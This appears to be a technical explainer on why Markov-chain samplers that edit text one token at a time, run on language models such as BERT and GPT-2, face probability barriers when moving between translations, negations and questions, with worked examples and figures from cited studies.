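# Why changing a sentence's meaning, language or stance requires crossing incoherent intermediate text

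## Texts, their probabilities, and chains that edit them

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, having learned from a large body of writing which words tend to occur together. Such models can write text one word at a time, but researchers also use them to edit finished text. An editing procedure makes a small random change, weighs the result by the model's probabilities, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting sequence of texts is a Markov chain, which means that each step depends only on the current text. These chains move easily between texts that differ in a word or two, but they rarely get from a text to its translation or its denial, or from a refusal to an answer, because the texts in between are mixtures to which the model gives very little probability.

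Take the English sentence "The black cat sleeps" and its French translation, "Le chat noir dort". Each has four words and they share none. An editor that replaces one word at a time, working from left to right, produces this sequence:

- The black cat sleeps
- Le black cat sleeps
- Le chat cat sleeps
- Le chat noir sleeps
- Le chat noir dort

The first and last lines are good sentences. The three between them belong to neither language, and the middle one mentions the cat twice and leaves out its colour. Changing the order of the replacements does not help much. If the editor uses only the words of the two sentences, each in its own place, there are 24 possible orders and 14 possible mixtures, and every order passes through three of the mixtures.

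### Two kinds of model

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words; the examples here treat each word as one token. A left-to-right model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, gives the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

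The last factor is the probability of a special token that marks the end of the text. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, explains why the product needs it: without the end mark, the probabilities of all texts of any given length would add up to 1, so the total over all lengths would be infinite. Suppose, for example, that the model gives the four words of the English sentence probabilities of 0.05, 0.001, 0.02 and 0.01, and the end mark 0.1. The sentence then has a probability of one in a billion, which is ordinary for a good sentence because there are so many others.

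A masked model, of which Google's BERT is the best known, takes a text with one token blanked out and gives the probability of each candidate for the gap, using the words on both sides. It does not give a probability for the whole text, though one might be recovered from the gap-filling probabilities. These can be inconsistent with one another, but Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, argued from earlier work that the inconsistencies tend to be negligible in practice.

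Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*. Suppose an editor changes "black" to "white" and "cat" to "dog", in either order. At each step, the model gives the ratio of the new word's probability to the old word's. If these ratios came from a single distribution over whole texts, their product would be the same in both orders. The researchers tested 300 such pairs of changes on each of five masked models. On average, the logarithm of the product differed between the two orders by 0.64 to 0.80, or roughly a factor of two in the product itself. GPT-2 does define probabilities for whole texts, so its difference was exactly zero.

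A factor of two is small compared with a factor of a thousand or a million, so we can still speak approximately of a text's probability under a masked model. The approximation may be worse for mixtures like those above, because the test drew its replacements from each model's 50 most probable candidates, and the disagreement grew where the two tokens strongly influenced each other.

### Energy, modes and barriers

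Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so we usually take logarithms. The energy of a text is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, $E(x)=-\ln p(x)$, measured in nats, so improbable text has high energy. The name comes from physics, where systems settle into low-energy states. The sentence with a probability of one in a billion has an energy of 20.7 nats, and each additional 6.9 nats makes a text 1,000 times less probable.

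Probable texts tend to come in groups of similar texts, such as the English answers to a question or the refusals of a request. Such a group is called a mode. This definition doesn't settle exactly which texts belong to a mode, but it is precise enough for most purposes. Sana and colleagues define a stricter counterpart, a basin, which is a set of texts that meets a condition at every position where replacing the token could take a text out of the set. At each such position, the current token must be the one the model rates most probable, and it must lead every token that would take the text out of the set by at least a fixed margin.

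A hybrid is a text, such as "Le chat cat sleeps", that takes some of its tokens from one fluent text and the rest from another. Whether a chain has to pass through hybrids depends on which moves it can make. The chains discussed here replace, insert or delete one token at a time. Some samplers allow only replacement, which keeps the length of the text fixed.

With the moves settled, the barrier between two texts has an exact definition. List every path of allowed moves from text $x$ to text $y$. Find the highest energy on each path, pick the path on which that highest energy is lowest, and subtract the energy of the starting text:

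$$B(x\to y)=\min_{\text{paths}}\ \max_{z\ \text{on the path}}E(z)\;-\;E(x)$$

Suppose the English sentence has an energy of 21 nats and the French one 23, and the path between them with the lowest peak reaches 36. The barrier is then 15 nats from the English side and 13 from the French. A rise of 15 nats means that the text at the peak is about three million times less probable than the English sentence. Because the barrier is defined by the path with the lowest peak, a very improbable hybrid on one path doesn't imply a barrier if another path avoids it.

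### Gibbs sampling and Metropolis–Hastings

Two recipes account for most of the chains that researchers run on text. Gibbs sampling, also known as Glauber dynamics in the form described here, goes as follows:

1. Pick a position in the text at random and remove the token there.
2. Compute the probability of every token in the vocabulary for that position, given all the other tokens.
3. Draw one token from those probabilities and put it in the gap. It may well be the token that was there before.
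4. Repeat from the new text.

This suits a masked model, which computes step 2 in one pass. The step takes a lot of computation with a model that scores only whole texts because, as Ou notes, the sampler has to try each vocabulary token in the gap and score the complete text every time.

Metropolis–Hastings separates suggesting a change from making it. The user chooses a target distribution $p$, the one that the chain's long-run frequencies are to match, and a proposal rule $q$, where $q(x'\mid x)$ is the chance of suggesting text $x'$ when the current text is $x$. At each step the chain draws a suggestion $x'$ and moves to it with probability

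$$A=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

If the chain rejects the suggestion, it keeps the old text and counts it once more. The two $q$ terms correct for a rule that suggests some changes more often than their reversals. When the rule is symmetric, they cancel, leaving only the ratio of the two texts' probabilities. The chain then always accepts a change to a more probable text.

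Suppose the current text is "The black cat sleeps", the suggestion is "Le black cat sleeps", and the hybrid is 1,000 times less probable. With symmetric proposals, the chain accepts this suggestion with probability 0.001. If it does, it will always accept a suggestion to restore "The" at the next step, but will probably reject one that makes the text even less probable. The suggestion of "Le" is also rare. If the rule picks a position and a replacement uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, "Le" comes up for the first position about once in 200,000 steps.

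Gibbs sampling is the special case in which the proposal rule is the model's own distribution for the chosen position. The formula then always gives exactly 1, because the chain proposes a less probable token less often, in the same proportion. A Gibbs chain therefore never rejects a proposal, but it still faces barriers because it rarely draws an improbable token and keeps redrawing the old one. Yamakoshi and colleagues give the example of "Papua New Guinea". Once a chain reaches those three words, it is unlikely to change any one of them while the other two stay in place.

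*CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) uses Metropolis–Hastings to edit sentences one word at a time. At each step, the program picks a word at random and proposes replacing it, deleting it or inserting a new one, each with probability one third. Any sentence can reach any other, since the chain could delete every word of the first and then insert every word of the second. This helps guarantee correct long-run frequencies when the chain runs "for a sufficient number of steps" (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026). The guarantee sets no limit on that number, and barriers can make it enormous. In theory the chain could start from any sentence, but for paraphrasing *CGMH* starts from the original because convergence from an arbitrary sentence would take too long.

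### Why anyone runs such a chain

A masked model fills gaps and has no built-in order in which to write, so refilling one gap after another is a natural way to generate text with it. Sana and colleagues show that the resulting chain has well-defined long-run frequencies if every token has positive probability in every gap, even when the gap-filling probabilities do not fit any single distribution.

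Left-to-right models can generate text without a chain, but they are poorly suited to conditions on the whole text. An advertisement may have to contain both "BMW" and "sports" (an example from Miao and colleagues), but a left-to-right model fixes the first words before generating the rest. One remedy is to generate many texts and discard the failures. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, using test files for the database program SQLite, which must follow a formal grammar. Of 500 files that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated, 2 were valid. Another remedy is to block every token that would break the grammar during generation. All the files are then valid, but their relative frequencies differ from those implied by the model's probabilities. A Metropolis–Hastings chain can correct this. Its target is proportional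 to the model's probability for valid texts and zero for all others. The total needed to normalize these probabilities can't be computed, but it cancels because the acceptance formula uses their ratio.

The same cancellation lets researchers sample from a sharpened version of a model, in which every text's probability is raised to some power, which makes probable texts more probable and the rest less so. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that sharpening token by token gives a different result. In their example, the two-token text "ab" has probability 0.40, "aa" has 0, and "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives "a" a weight of 0.16 as first token and "b" a weight of 0.125, so "a" is more likely. Squaring the probability of the first token alone gives "a" a weight of 0.16 and "b" a weight of 0.25, so "b" is more likely. The correct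 weights require a sum over every possible continuation, which is infeasible for long texts, so Karan and Du run a chain. They and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues both use moves that rewrite everything after a random point, which are much larger than single-token moves.

Researchers also use chains to survey what a model tends to produce. Yamakoshi and colleagues collected 5,000 sentences from long chains on BERT and compared their vocabulary and grammar with those of BERT's training text. How well such a sample represents the model depends on how widely the chain moves, since a chain that never leaves the mode where it began samples only from that mode.

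Ordinary left-to-right sampling doesn't have to cross incoherent text, because it draws each text afresh. Karan and Du point out that drawing one token after another from the next-token probabilities samples directly from the distribution over whole texts. A model asked for a sentence about a cat can produce one in English and then one in French without producing "Le chat cat sleeps" in between. Such hybrids are still improbable, but they don't obstruct this kind of sampling. A barrier is therefore a property of a distribution together with a set of moves, not of a model alone.

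### Incoherent text and improbable text

A hybrid affects a chain only through the probability the model gives it, whether or not it makes sense to a reader. A chain could easily pass through nonsense that had a high probability, but would have trouble passing through a sensible sentence that had a very low one.

An ungrammatical string can be more probable than a grammatical one. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) combine "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". The eight resulting strings sit at the corners of a cube whose edges are one-word replacements. Three of them are grammatical, but GPT-2 gives one of these, "The moons emerge", a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People mostly write about one moon, and Hu and colleagues suggest that a string's probability reflects how likely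 anyone is to want to express its message, as well as whether it is grammatical.

In a larger test, they pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English collections and measured how well probability separates the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, no model or scoring formula exceeded 0.75. But when they compared each sentence only with a slightly altered version of itself, the models gave the grammatical version the higher probability about 80% of the time. The second result is more relevant to chains, because a single-token move also compares two nearly identical texts. Probability is a fair guide to grammar in these comparisons, but the exceptions are common enough to use in experiments. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares improbable grammatical sentences with probable ungrammatical ones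 to find out which property a model's internal signals track.

Grammar is only part of coherence, but human judgements of naturalness show a similar pattern. Yamakoshi and colleagues asked 1,016 fluent English speakers to rate 4,040 sentences, most of them from chains on BERT, on a scale from "very weird" to "completely natural". The ratings were only loosely related to BERT's scores. Sentences from Wikipedia generally scored worse than the chains' output, yet people found them more natural. Part of the mismatch may come from the score, which adds up gap-filling probabilities and is not a true text probability. It also favours words that make each other more predictable, such as repeated phrases.

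The most extreme case comes from Sana and colleagues, who ran 30 chains of 10,000 steps each on BERT and looked for texts that stayed unchanged. The one that lasted longest was a row of 15 full stops. BERT assigned each full stop a probability of at least 0.997 given the other 14, and the chain stayed there for 4,950 steps.

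## Why a mixture of two good texts is a bad text

BERT's chain stayed stuck on 15 full stops because each one was probable given the other 14. In fluent text, too, each token is probable largely because of the tokens around it. If an editor replaces some of them with tokens from another text, the remaining ones lose the context that made them probable, as even a two-word example can show.

### Two phrases and their hybrids

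Suppose a model of two-word phrases gives "New York" and "San Diego" a probability of 0.495 each, and the hybrids "New Diego" and "San York" 0.005 each. Half of all phrases begin with "New" and half with "San", and half end in "York" and half in "Diego", so only the pairings differ in probability. A program that drew the two words independently would produce a hybrid half the time. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars" become "Harry Wars".

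Now run Gibbs sampling from "New York". The chain picks one of the two positions at random. If it picks the first, it removes "New" and has to fill the gap before "York". The candidates are "New York", at 0.495, and "San York", at 0.005, so it draws "San" with probability

$$\frac{0.005}{0.495+0.005}=0.01$$

The second position works the same way, with "Diego" as the unlikely draw. Whichever position is resampled, the chain leaves "New York" with probability 0.01, so it stays there for 100 steps on average.

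The chain doesn't stay long on a hybrid. From "New Diego", if it picks the first position, it draws "San" with probability 0.99 and reaches "San Diego". If it picks the second, it draws "York" with probability 0.99 and returns to "New York", where it began. Half of all departures therefore end without a crossing.

Let $T$ be the expected number of steps from "New York" to "San Diego", and $H$ the expected number from a hybrid. Each is one step plus whatever remains afterwards:

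$$T=1+0.99\,T+0.01\,H,\qquad H=1+0.495\,T+0.01\,H$$

The solution is $T\approx 202$ and $H\approx 102$. The chain takes about 100 steps to leave, does so twice on average, and spends the other two steps on hybrids.

If the hybrids have a probability of one in a million each, the chance of leaving falls to two in a million per step, and the crossing takes about a million steps. If all four phrases have a probability of 0.25, the crossing takes eight steps. The four words are equally common in every version. The barrier is zero when the phrases are equally probable, 4.6 nats in the original example and 13.1 nats when the hybrids are one in a million. The 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 0.495/0.005, or 99. Once the barrier is more than a few nats high, each additional 2.3 nats makes the crossing take about ten times as long.

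### What one join costs

The same reasoning applies to texts of any length. Let $a_1$ be the first $k$ tokens of text A, $a_2$ the rest of A, and $b_1$ the first $k$ tokens of text B. Replacing $a_1$ with $b_1$ gives a hybrid text, $b_1$ followed by $a_2$, and the place where the two parts meet is called a join.

The probability of a text is the probability of its opening times the probability of its ending given that opening. In energies, the product becomes a sum. Let $E(b_1)$ be the energy of $b_1$ as an opening, and $E(a_2\mid b_1)$ the energy of $a_2$ as a continuation of $b_1$. Then

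$$E(b_1a_2)-E(a_1a_2)=\big[E(b_1)-E(a_1)\big]+\big[E(a_2\mid b_1)-E(a_2\mid a_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much more surprising B's opening is than A's, and it is negative if B's opening is more common. The second is how much more surprising A's ending is after B's opening than after its own. When "San York" replaces "New York", the first bracket is zero because the two openings are equally common. The second is 4.6 nats because "York" has a probability of 0.99 after "New" and 0.01 after "San". In the earlier hybrid "Le chat cat sleeps", the opening "Le chat" and the ending "cat sleeps" are both fine, but the hybrid is improbable because "cat sleeps" rarely follows "Le chat".

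This formula gives the rise for one particular pair of texts. For an average, draw A and B independently from the model's own distribution. The first bracket then averages to zero, since both openings come from the same source. To average the second, compare each surprise with $E(a_2)$, the surprise of the ending when nothing is known about the opening. This splits the bracket into two parts:

$$\underbrace{E(a_2)-E(a_2\mid a_1)}_{\text{help from the right opening}}\;+\;\underbrace{E(a_2\mid b_1)-E(a_2)}_{\text{harm from the wrong opening}}$$

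The average of the first part is the mutual information between opening and ending, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The average of the second part is the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards), named by Daniel Palomar and Sergio Verdú. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which compare two distributions by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Here one distribution pairs openings with endings as they occur in the model's texts, and the other pairs them at random. Mutual information averages over the model's pairs, while lautum information averages over the random pairs, with the ratio inverted. *Information-theoretic Analysis of the Gibbs Algorithm* (2024) defines both quantities and calls their sum the symmetrized KL information. That sum, $I+L$, is the average rise in energy at a join.

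We can check this on the two phrases, using bits (logarithms to base 2; one bit is 0.69 nats). The mutual information is 0.92 bits and the lautum information is 2.33, for a total of 3.25. A direct count gives the same result. Half of the randomly combined phrases are hybrids, compared with 1% of the model's own phrases, and a hybrid's energy is 6.63 bits higher than that of "New York". The average rise is therefore (0.50 − 0.01) × 6.63, or 3.25 bits. This is less than 6.63 bits because the two draws are often the same phrase, and swapping their openings then changes nothing.

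Mutual information alone can badly understate the average rise. When the probability of each hybrid falls to one in a million, mutual information increases only from 0.92 to 1.00 bits, because a choice between two phrases contains at most one bit, while lautum information increases from 2.33 to 8.47 bits. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme distribution, in which all the tokens of a text must be identical. The mutual information between a text's halves is then the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10.8 nats for GPT-2, however long the text is. Every hybrid of two different texts has a probability of zero, so no single-token move can leave a text. Because lautum information is never negative, the average rise is at least as large as the mutual information, but mutual information puts no upper limit on it.

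*Umlaut information* (2025) notes that both quantities vanish only when the two parts are independent. In that case the second bracket is zero for every pair of texts, and the barrier disappears too. An example is a form that records a person's birthday and favourite colour, if the two are independent. Mixing an old form with a new one gives two hybrids, one with the new birthday and the old colour, the other with the old birthday and the new colour. The hybrids' energies add up to the same total as those of the two original forms, so at least one hybrid is at least as probable as the less probable original. An editor that can replace each entry in one move therefore only has to climb the difference in energy, if any, between the starting form and the finished one.

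### Why the order of edits matters

A path between longer texts passes through many hybrids, and the probability of the least likely one depends on the order of the edits. Suppose that A and B have 20 tokens each, are equally probable and differ at every position. Suppose also that only neighbouring tokens affect each other, and that each join between a token from A and a token from B lowers the hybrid's log-probability by 3 nats.

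Two editors can make the same 20 replacements in different orders. The first works from left to right, so each hybrid has a single join between the two texts, which moves along with the edits and disappears with the last one. That join raises the hybrid's negative log-probability by 3 nats, making it 20 times less probable than either original. The second editor starts by changing every second token. After ten edits, each token is next to tokens from the other text, so the hybrid has 19 joins. Together they add 57 nats, making the hybrid about $6\times10^{24}$ times less probable than either original.

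The barrier is 3 nats because it depends only on the best path. A Gibbs chain picks positions at random, but the energies still affect which changes it makes. One change in the middle of the text creates two joins between old and new text. Extending the changed stretch at either edge adds no more joins, while a change elsewhere adds two, so the chain is more likely to enlarge an existing stretch than to scatter its changes.

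Now suppose instead that every pair of tokens interacts, however far apart they are, and that each mismatched pair lowers the text's log-probability by 3/20 of a nat. The first edit creates 19 mismatched pairs and lowers the log-probability by 2.85 nats, almost the same as the first edit at the end of the text in the previous example. After ten edits, each of the ten new tokens mismatches each of the ten old ones. Those 100 pairs lower the log-probability by 15 nats, making the text about 3 million times less likely, whichever ten tokens the editor has changed.

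| Order of edits | Half-way energy, neighbours only | Half-way energy, every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 3 nats (1 join) | 15 nats |
| Outwards from the middle | 6 nats (2 joins) | 15 nats |
| Random | 30 nats on average (10 joins) | 15 nats |
| Every second token first | 57 nats (19 joins) | 15 nats |

If the texts grow to 40 tokens and the penalty per pair shrinks in proportion, to 3/40 of a nat, the half-way penalty doubles to 30 nats when all pairs interact. When only neighbours interact, the penalty on the best path stays at 3 nats.

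Physicists call the all-pairs arrangement a mean-field model. *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2007) studies Gibbs sampling in a version where each of $n$ sites has one of two values. When the interactions are weak, the chain's state becomes nearly independent of its starting point in a number of steps proportional to $n\log n$. When they are strong, the states split into two groups. A chain confined to one group still settles about as quickly, so the slow part is crossing between the groups.

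Many arrangements lie between these two. Berger, Kenyon and colleagues (2005), in *Glauber Dynamics on Trees and Hyperbolic Graphs*, study sites joined by an arbitrary network of links. Their proof changes one state into another a site at a time, in a fixed order, and counts the links between changed and unchanged sites. The count at the worst moment, under the best order, is the network's cut-width. It is 1 for a row of tokens and 100 for 20 tokens that all interact. For sites with two possible values, they prove that the relaxation time, a close relative of the mixing time, is at most

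$$n\,e^{(4\xi+2\Delta)\beta}$$

where $\xi$ is the cut-width, $\Delta$ the largest number of links at any site and $\beta$ the strength of the interaction.

Trees have small cut-widths. A binary tree with ten levels below the root has 2,047 sites, but they can be edited in an order that never leaves more than ten links mismatched. The cut-width grows with the tree's depth, and so with the logarithm of its size, which keeps the relaxation time polynomial in the number of sites. Berger and colleagues find that, on a related family of networks, the relaxation time can be polynomial even when distant sites are strongly correlated, so long-range dependence alone does not show that a barrier is enormous.

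This result is encouraging for text, since grammar and document organization are often described as trees. However, the sampler in the proof can change any site, including those near the root. In a text, the upper levels of the tree would be things like the topic or language, which are not tokens, so an editor can't change them directly. Suppose that 20 tokens depend on one another only through a hidden choice between two languages, and that each token is 20 times more probable in its own language than in the other. A hybrid with ten tokens from each language is then about 29 nats above either pure text, regardless of the order in which the editor made the changes. A single hidden choice therefore produces the same kind of barrier as interactions between all pairs, even though the mutual information between the halves of such a text is at most one bit.

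### How far dependence reaches in real text

If tokens affected each other only within some fixed distance, a model's predictions would stop improving once the model had that much preceding text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested this with four language models. They measured the code length, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to what comes next. On web pages, the code length kept falling as the preceding text grew to about 10,000 characters, or 2,000 tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Encyclopedia articles behaved similarly, though poems seemed to reach a plateau. They conclude that text can depend directly on text nearly 10,000 characters away, which rules out the neighbours-only arrangement for most prose.

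An older approach measures how strongly two single characters or tokens are correlated at a given distance. Scheibner and colleagues found that most of the correlation between characters fades within 5 to 10 characters, but a weak correlation extends over thousands. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measured how correlations between tokens decay in two other collections. We can learn little about hybrids from such measurements, because a join separates a whole opening from a whole ending. Chen and colleagues demonstrate the difference with two artificial families of distributions whose correlations between single sites decay in the same way. The mutual information between the two halves of a sequence grows as a power of the sequence's length in one family, but only as the logarithm of the length in the other.

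*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports the most extensive measurements of mutual information between blocks of text. The study used 500 old books and 500 scientific documents. At chosen points in each one, the same model scored the text that followed twice, once with an equally long stretch of preceding text and once with none. The difference between the scores estimates the mutual information between the two stretches. Across four models, this estimate grew as a power of the stretch length, with an exponent between 0.56 and 0.66, over three orders of magnitude and without a plateau. Doubling both stretches therefore multiplies the information by about 1.5.

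A difference between two scores need not equal the true mutual information, so Lufkin and colleagues also estimated a lower bound. For this they scored each continuation after 288 unrelated stretches as well as after its own. For books, the results were as follows, with token counts based on about four bytes per token:

| Length of each stretch | Approximate tokens | Estimated lower bound | In nats |
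|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KiB | 250 | 101 bits | 70 |
| 16 KiB | 4,000 | 600 bits | 416 |
| 64 KiB | 16,000 | 1,282 bits | 889 |

If a model's probabilities match those of real text, these figures are also lower bounds on the average rise at a join. Joining the opening of one book to the ending of another, with 250 tokens from each, would add at least 70 nats on average, making the hybrid about $10^{30}$ times less probable. The figures come from only 96 pairs of stretches of text at each length, and Lufkin and colleagues stress that they are sample estimates with no guarantee. Still, they were fairly close to the simpler estimates from the two scores.

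Chen and colleagues come closer still to measuring the energy of hybrids. In one of their methods, they shuffle the endings of texts, so that each follows the opening of another text, and calculate how much the model's log-probability for the endings falls. They use this fall to estimate mutual information, but it also exactly equals the average rise in the model's energy when one text's opening replaces another's. This holds even if the model describes real text imperfectly, because the difference in energy between the openings averages to zero.

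They ran the test with Llama 3.1 405B on books and Wikipedia articles. For texts they divided into unequal parts, their fitted curves give an average rise of roughly 400 to 550 nats at a total length of 1,000 tokens. That is several times the 110 or so nats that Lufkin and colleagues' lower bounds would suggest at this length. A result above a lower bound doesn't contradict it, but these bounds lie close to Lufkin and colleagues' main estimates, so the two sets of measurements probably do disagree about the size of the effect. Lufkin and colleagues point out that the earlier growth rates varied with the model, the collection and the method. Both figures are far larger than the 13 nats that the two-word chain took a million steps to cross.

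How fast the rise grows with length helps to place real text between the two arrangements. In Chen and colleagues' fits, doubling the length multiplies the rise by roughly 1.5 to 1.7. The rise would stay the same if only neighbours interacted, and would double if all pairs did, with the penalty per pair scaled as above. A simple tree doesn't fit either. If each site can take a fixed number of values, each link across a join can carry only a limited amount of information, and the number of these links grows with the logarithm of the length. The information between the parts could then grow no faster than that logarithm, but in text it grows as a power of the length.

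A hidden variable common to the whole text, such as its topic, could explain some of the long-range dependence. Scheibner and colleagues consider a model in which separate groups of words depend on one another only through such a variable, and predictions improve as more text identifies it more precisely. Because they saw no plateau in this improvement in some collections, they infer that knowing the variable would have to leave less than half a bit of uncertainty per character. A simple topic is therefore an unlikely explanation. Lufkin and colleagues' results also suggest that order matters. They cut the preceding text into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffled all but the last chunk. The measured information fell, most of all with the smallest chunks, though some of this fall may be because the models were trained on little scrambled text.

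Chen and colleagues' two methods also indicate why a join makes a text less probable. One compares an ending's log-probability after its own opening with that after a wrong opening, and the other compares it with that after no opening. Both give a drop of around 500 nats at 1,000 tokens, so the difference between them, which would be the lautum information if the model were exact, is small. A wrong opening therefore lowers the ending's probability little more than having no opening does, whereas in the two-phrase example most of the drop came from the presence of the wrong word. A hybrid of two long passages with a single join is thus about as improbable as two unrelated texts placed end to end. If the editor instead scatters its changes, the tokens on either side of each change no longer form a coherent passage from which the model can recover.

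All of these measurements pair passages from unrelated documents. Two English answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so the opening of one still helps predict the ending of the other. The rise where they are joined is probably much smaller.

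## Changing the meaning: negation and questions

A sentence and its negation share most of their words, so turning one into the other takes only a few edits. But English grammar often requires several of those edits together, and an editor that makes them one at a time has to leave the sentence ungrammatical in between.

### Negating a plain verb

To negate "She likes it", English adds "does" and "not" and changes "likes" to "like", which gives "She does not like it". An editor can make these three edits in any order:

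| After the first edit | After the second edit |
|---|---|
| She like it | She does like it, *or* She not like it |
| She does likes it | She does like it, *or* She does not likes it |
| She not likes it | She not like it, *or* She does not likes it |

Whichever of the three edits comes first, the result is ungrammatical. After two edits, the only possible grammatical result is "She does like it". Two of the six possible orders therefore pass through one ungrammatical string, and the other four pass through two.

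On the two better routes, the difficult part is adding "does", which changes the meaning only by adding emphasis, as in "She does like it". Inserting "not" then reverses the meaning in one grammatical step. Deleting "not" from "She does not like it" also takes one step and gives an affirmative sentence. But a chain that starts from "She likes it" must pass through an ungrammatical string to reach "She does not like it", unless it takes a longer route through other verbs.

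Many English sentences, such as "She is happy" and "She can swim", are easier to negate because they need only the word "not". But a sampler that allows only replacement can't make any of these changes, because the negative sentence is longer than the original.

### Words that depend on a negation

Removing a negation can also leave other words out of place. Deleting "not" from "He does not have any money" gives the ungrammatical "He does have any money". Linguists call words such as "any", "ever" and "yet" negative polarity items. They appear in negative sentences, in questions and after words like "hardly", but seldom in plain affirmative statements. Several can depend on one "not", so deleting it from "He has not ever paid any of it back yet" leaves "He has ever paid any of it back yet", where "ever", "any" and "yet" are all out of place.

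An editor can often avoid incoherent text by changing the words that depend on a negation before removing the negation itself. "He does not have money" and "He does have money" are both good sentences, so the barrier is low on this route, even though deleting "not" first would produce an improbable sentence. If three words depend on the negation, the editor has to change all three while it is still there. These edits don't necessarily make the text more probable, so a chain may well undo one before making the next.

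*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models give lower probability to sentences with such stranded words. It took sentences containing polarity items in 33 languages and altered each one so that the item lost its support, usually by deleting the negation or replacing it with another word. One English pair consists of "It suddenly did not seem to matter anymore" and the same sentence without "not". There are 12,866 pairs, including 212 in English. On average, the 12 multilingual models gave the original sentence the higher probability in 92% of pairs, and each exceeded 98% in English.

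Accuracy shows only which sentence a model prefers. For barriers we also need to know by how much, and Güven and colleagues report this for the seven languages that have both deletions and replacements. When they deleted the supporting word, the log-probability fell by 6.59 on average across the multilingual models. If these are natural logarithms, the altered sentence was typically about 700 times less probable. The drop increases with size among Google's Gemma models:

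| Model | Average fall in log-probability | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 5.48 | 240 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 6.19 | 490 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 6.97 | 1,100 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 7.89 | 2,700 |

The Llama and Apertus models show the same tendency, while the Qwen models level off. So a model that is better at the language can make the same edit harder for a chain. Güven and colleagues worried that deleting a word might raise a sentence's score simply by making it shorter. That would matter for a test of grammar but not here, because a chain that deletes the word gets the same increase.

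The pairs vary considerably around these averages. In about 9% of the deletion pairs, the models gave the altered sentence the higher probability, so a chain would readily accept the deletion. Some altered sentences are also acceptable English. Güven and colleagues removed "anyone" from their English list because "She talks to anyone" is fine without a negation (it means that she isn't choosy). Speakers who checked samples of the pairs flagged 30% of the English ones as lacking the intended contrast. The rate across all the English pairs is probably lower, since a third of each sample consisted of the pairs on which models had most strongly preferred the wrong sentence.

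How hard it is to remove a negation also depends on the language. In Spanish, "No vi ningún resultado" means "I didn't see any result", and "ningún" needs the "no" in front of the verb. Polish, Russian and Turkish have similar rules, and their words for "nobody" and "nothing" rarely occur in questions or conditionals, where English allows "anybody" and "anything". A writer who drops the negation in these languages has fewer ways to make the sentence grammatical again.

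Standard French negates a verb with two words, "ne" before it and "pas" after it, so "Elle vient" (she is coming) becomes "Elle ne vient pas". An editor that inserts one word at a time can avoid an incoherent intermediate sentence by inserting "pas" first. *Socioeconomic Dependencies of Linguistic Patterns in Twitter* (2018) explains that "ne" is optional in spoken French and obligatory only in standard writing. "Elle vient pas" is therefore an ordinary colloquial sentence with the negated meaning, and the editor can add "ne" later. Inserting "ne" first would be worse, because "Elle ne vient" sounds unfinished.

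How much the step disrupts coherence depends on the surrounding text. A missing "ne" is normal in a chat message but conspicuous in a contract where every other negation has one. Güven and colleagues left French out of their collection because judgements about its negation vary with register and dialect. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how multilingual models represent negation, avoids such variation by using a single form of negation in each language.

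Language models have learned the standard rules. *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) takes pairs of correct and incorrect sentences from an official Quebec language guide, including 114 pairs on standard negation. Strong models assigned the higher probability to the guide's preferred sentence about 95% of the time, while the majority of twelve native speakers chose it 93% of the time. A model can reach this rate even if the two probabilities in each pair are close, so the result is compatible with dropping "ne" making a sentence only slightly less probable.

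### From a statement to a question

Questions require similar coordination, because English moves or adds an auxiliary verb and often puts a question word in front. In an example from *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a chain starts from "Paris is located in France" and should reach "Which country is Paris located in?". Its target distribution multiplies a language-model score by a penalty for each broken rule. Under these rules, the sentence must begin with a question word, have an auxiliary verb such as "is" in second or third place, and contain "Paris" and "located".

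Suppose the chain begins by deleting "is", which leaves "Paris located in France". Zhang and colleagues found an acceptance ratio of $5.93\times10^{-12}$ for this edit, and they estimate that a single-word chain would take on the order of $10^{12}$ steps to make it. At that ratio, the chain would have to propose the deletion about $1.7\times10^{11}$ times on average before accepting it. *CGMH*, the single-word sampler they have in mind, proposes it once in 15 steps on average (five words, three operations), so the expected wait is about $2.5\times10^{12}$ steps, which agrees with their estimate.

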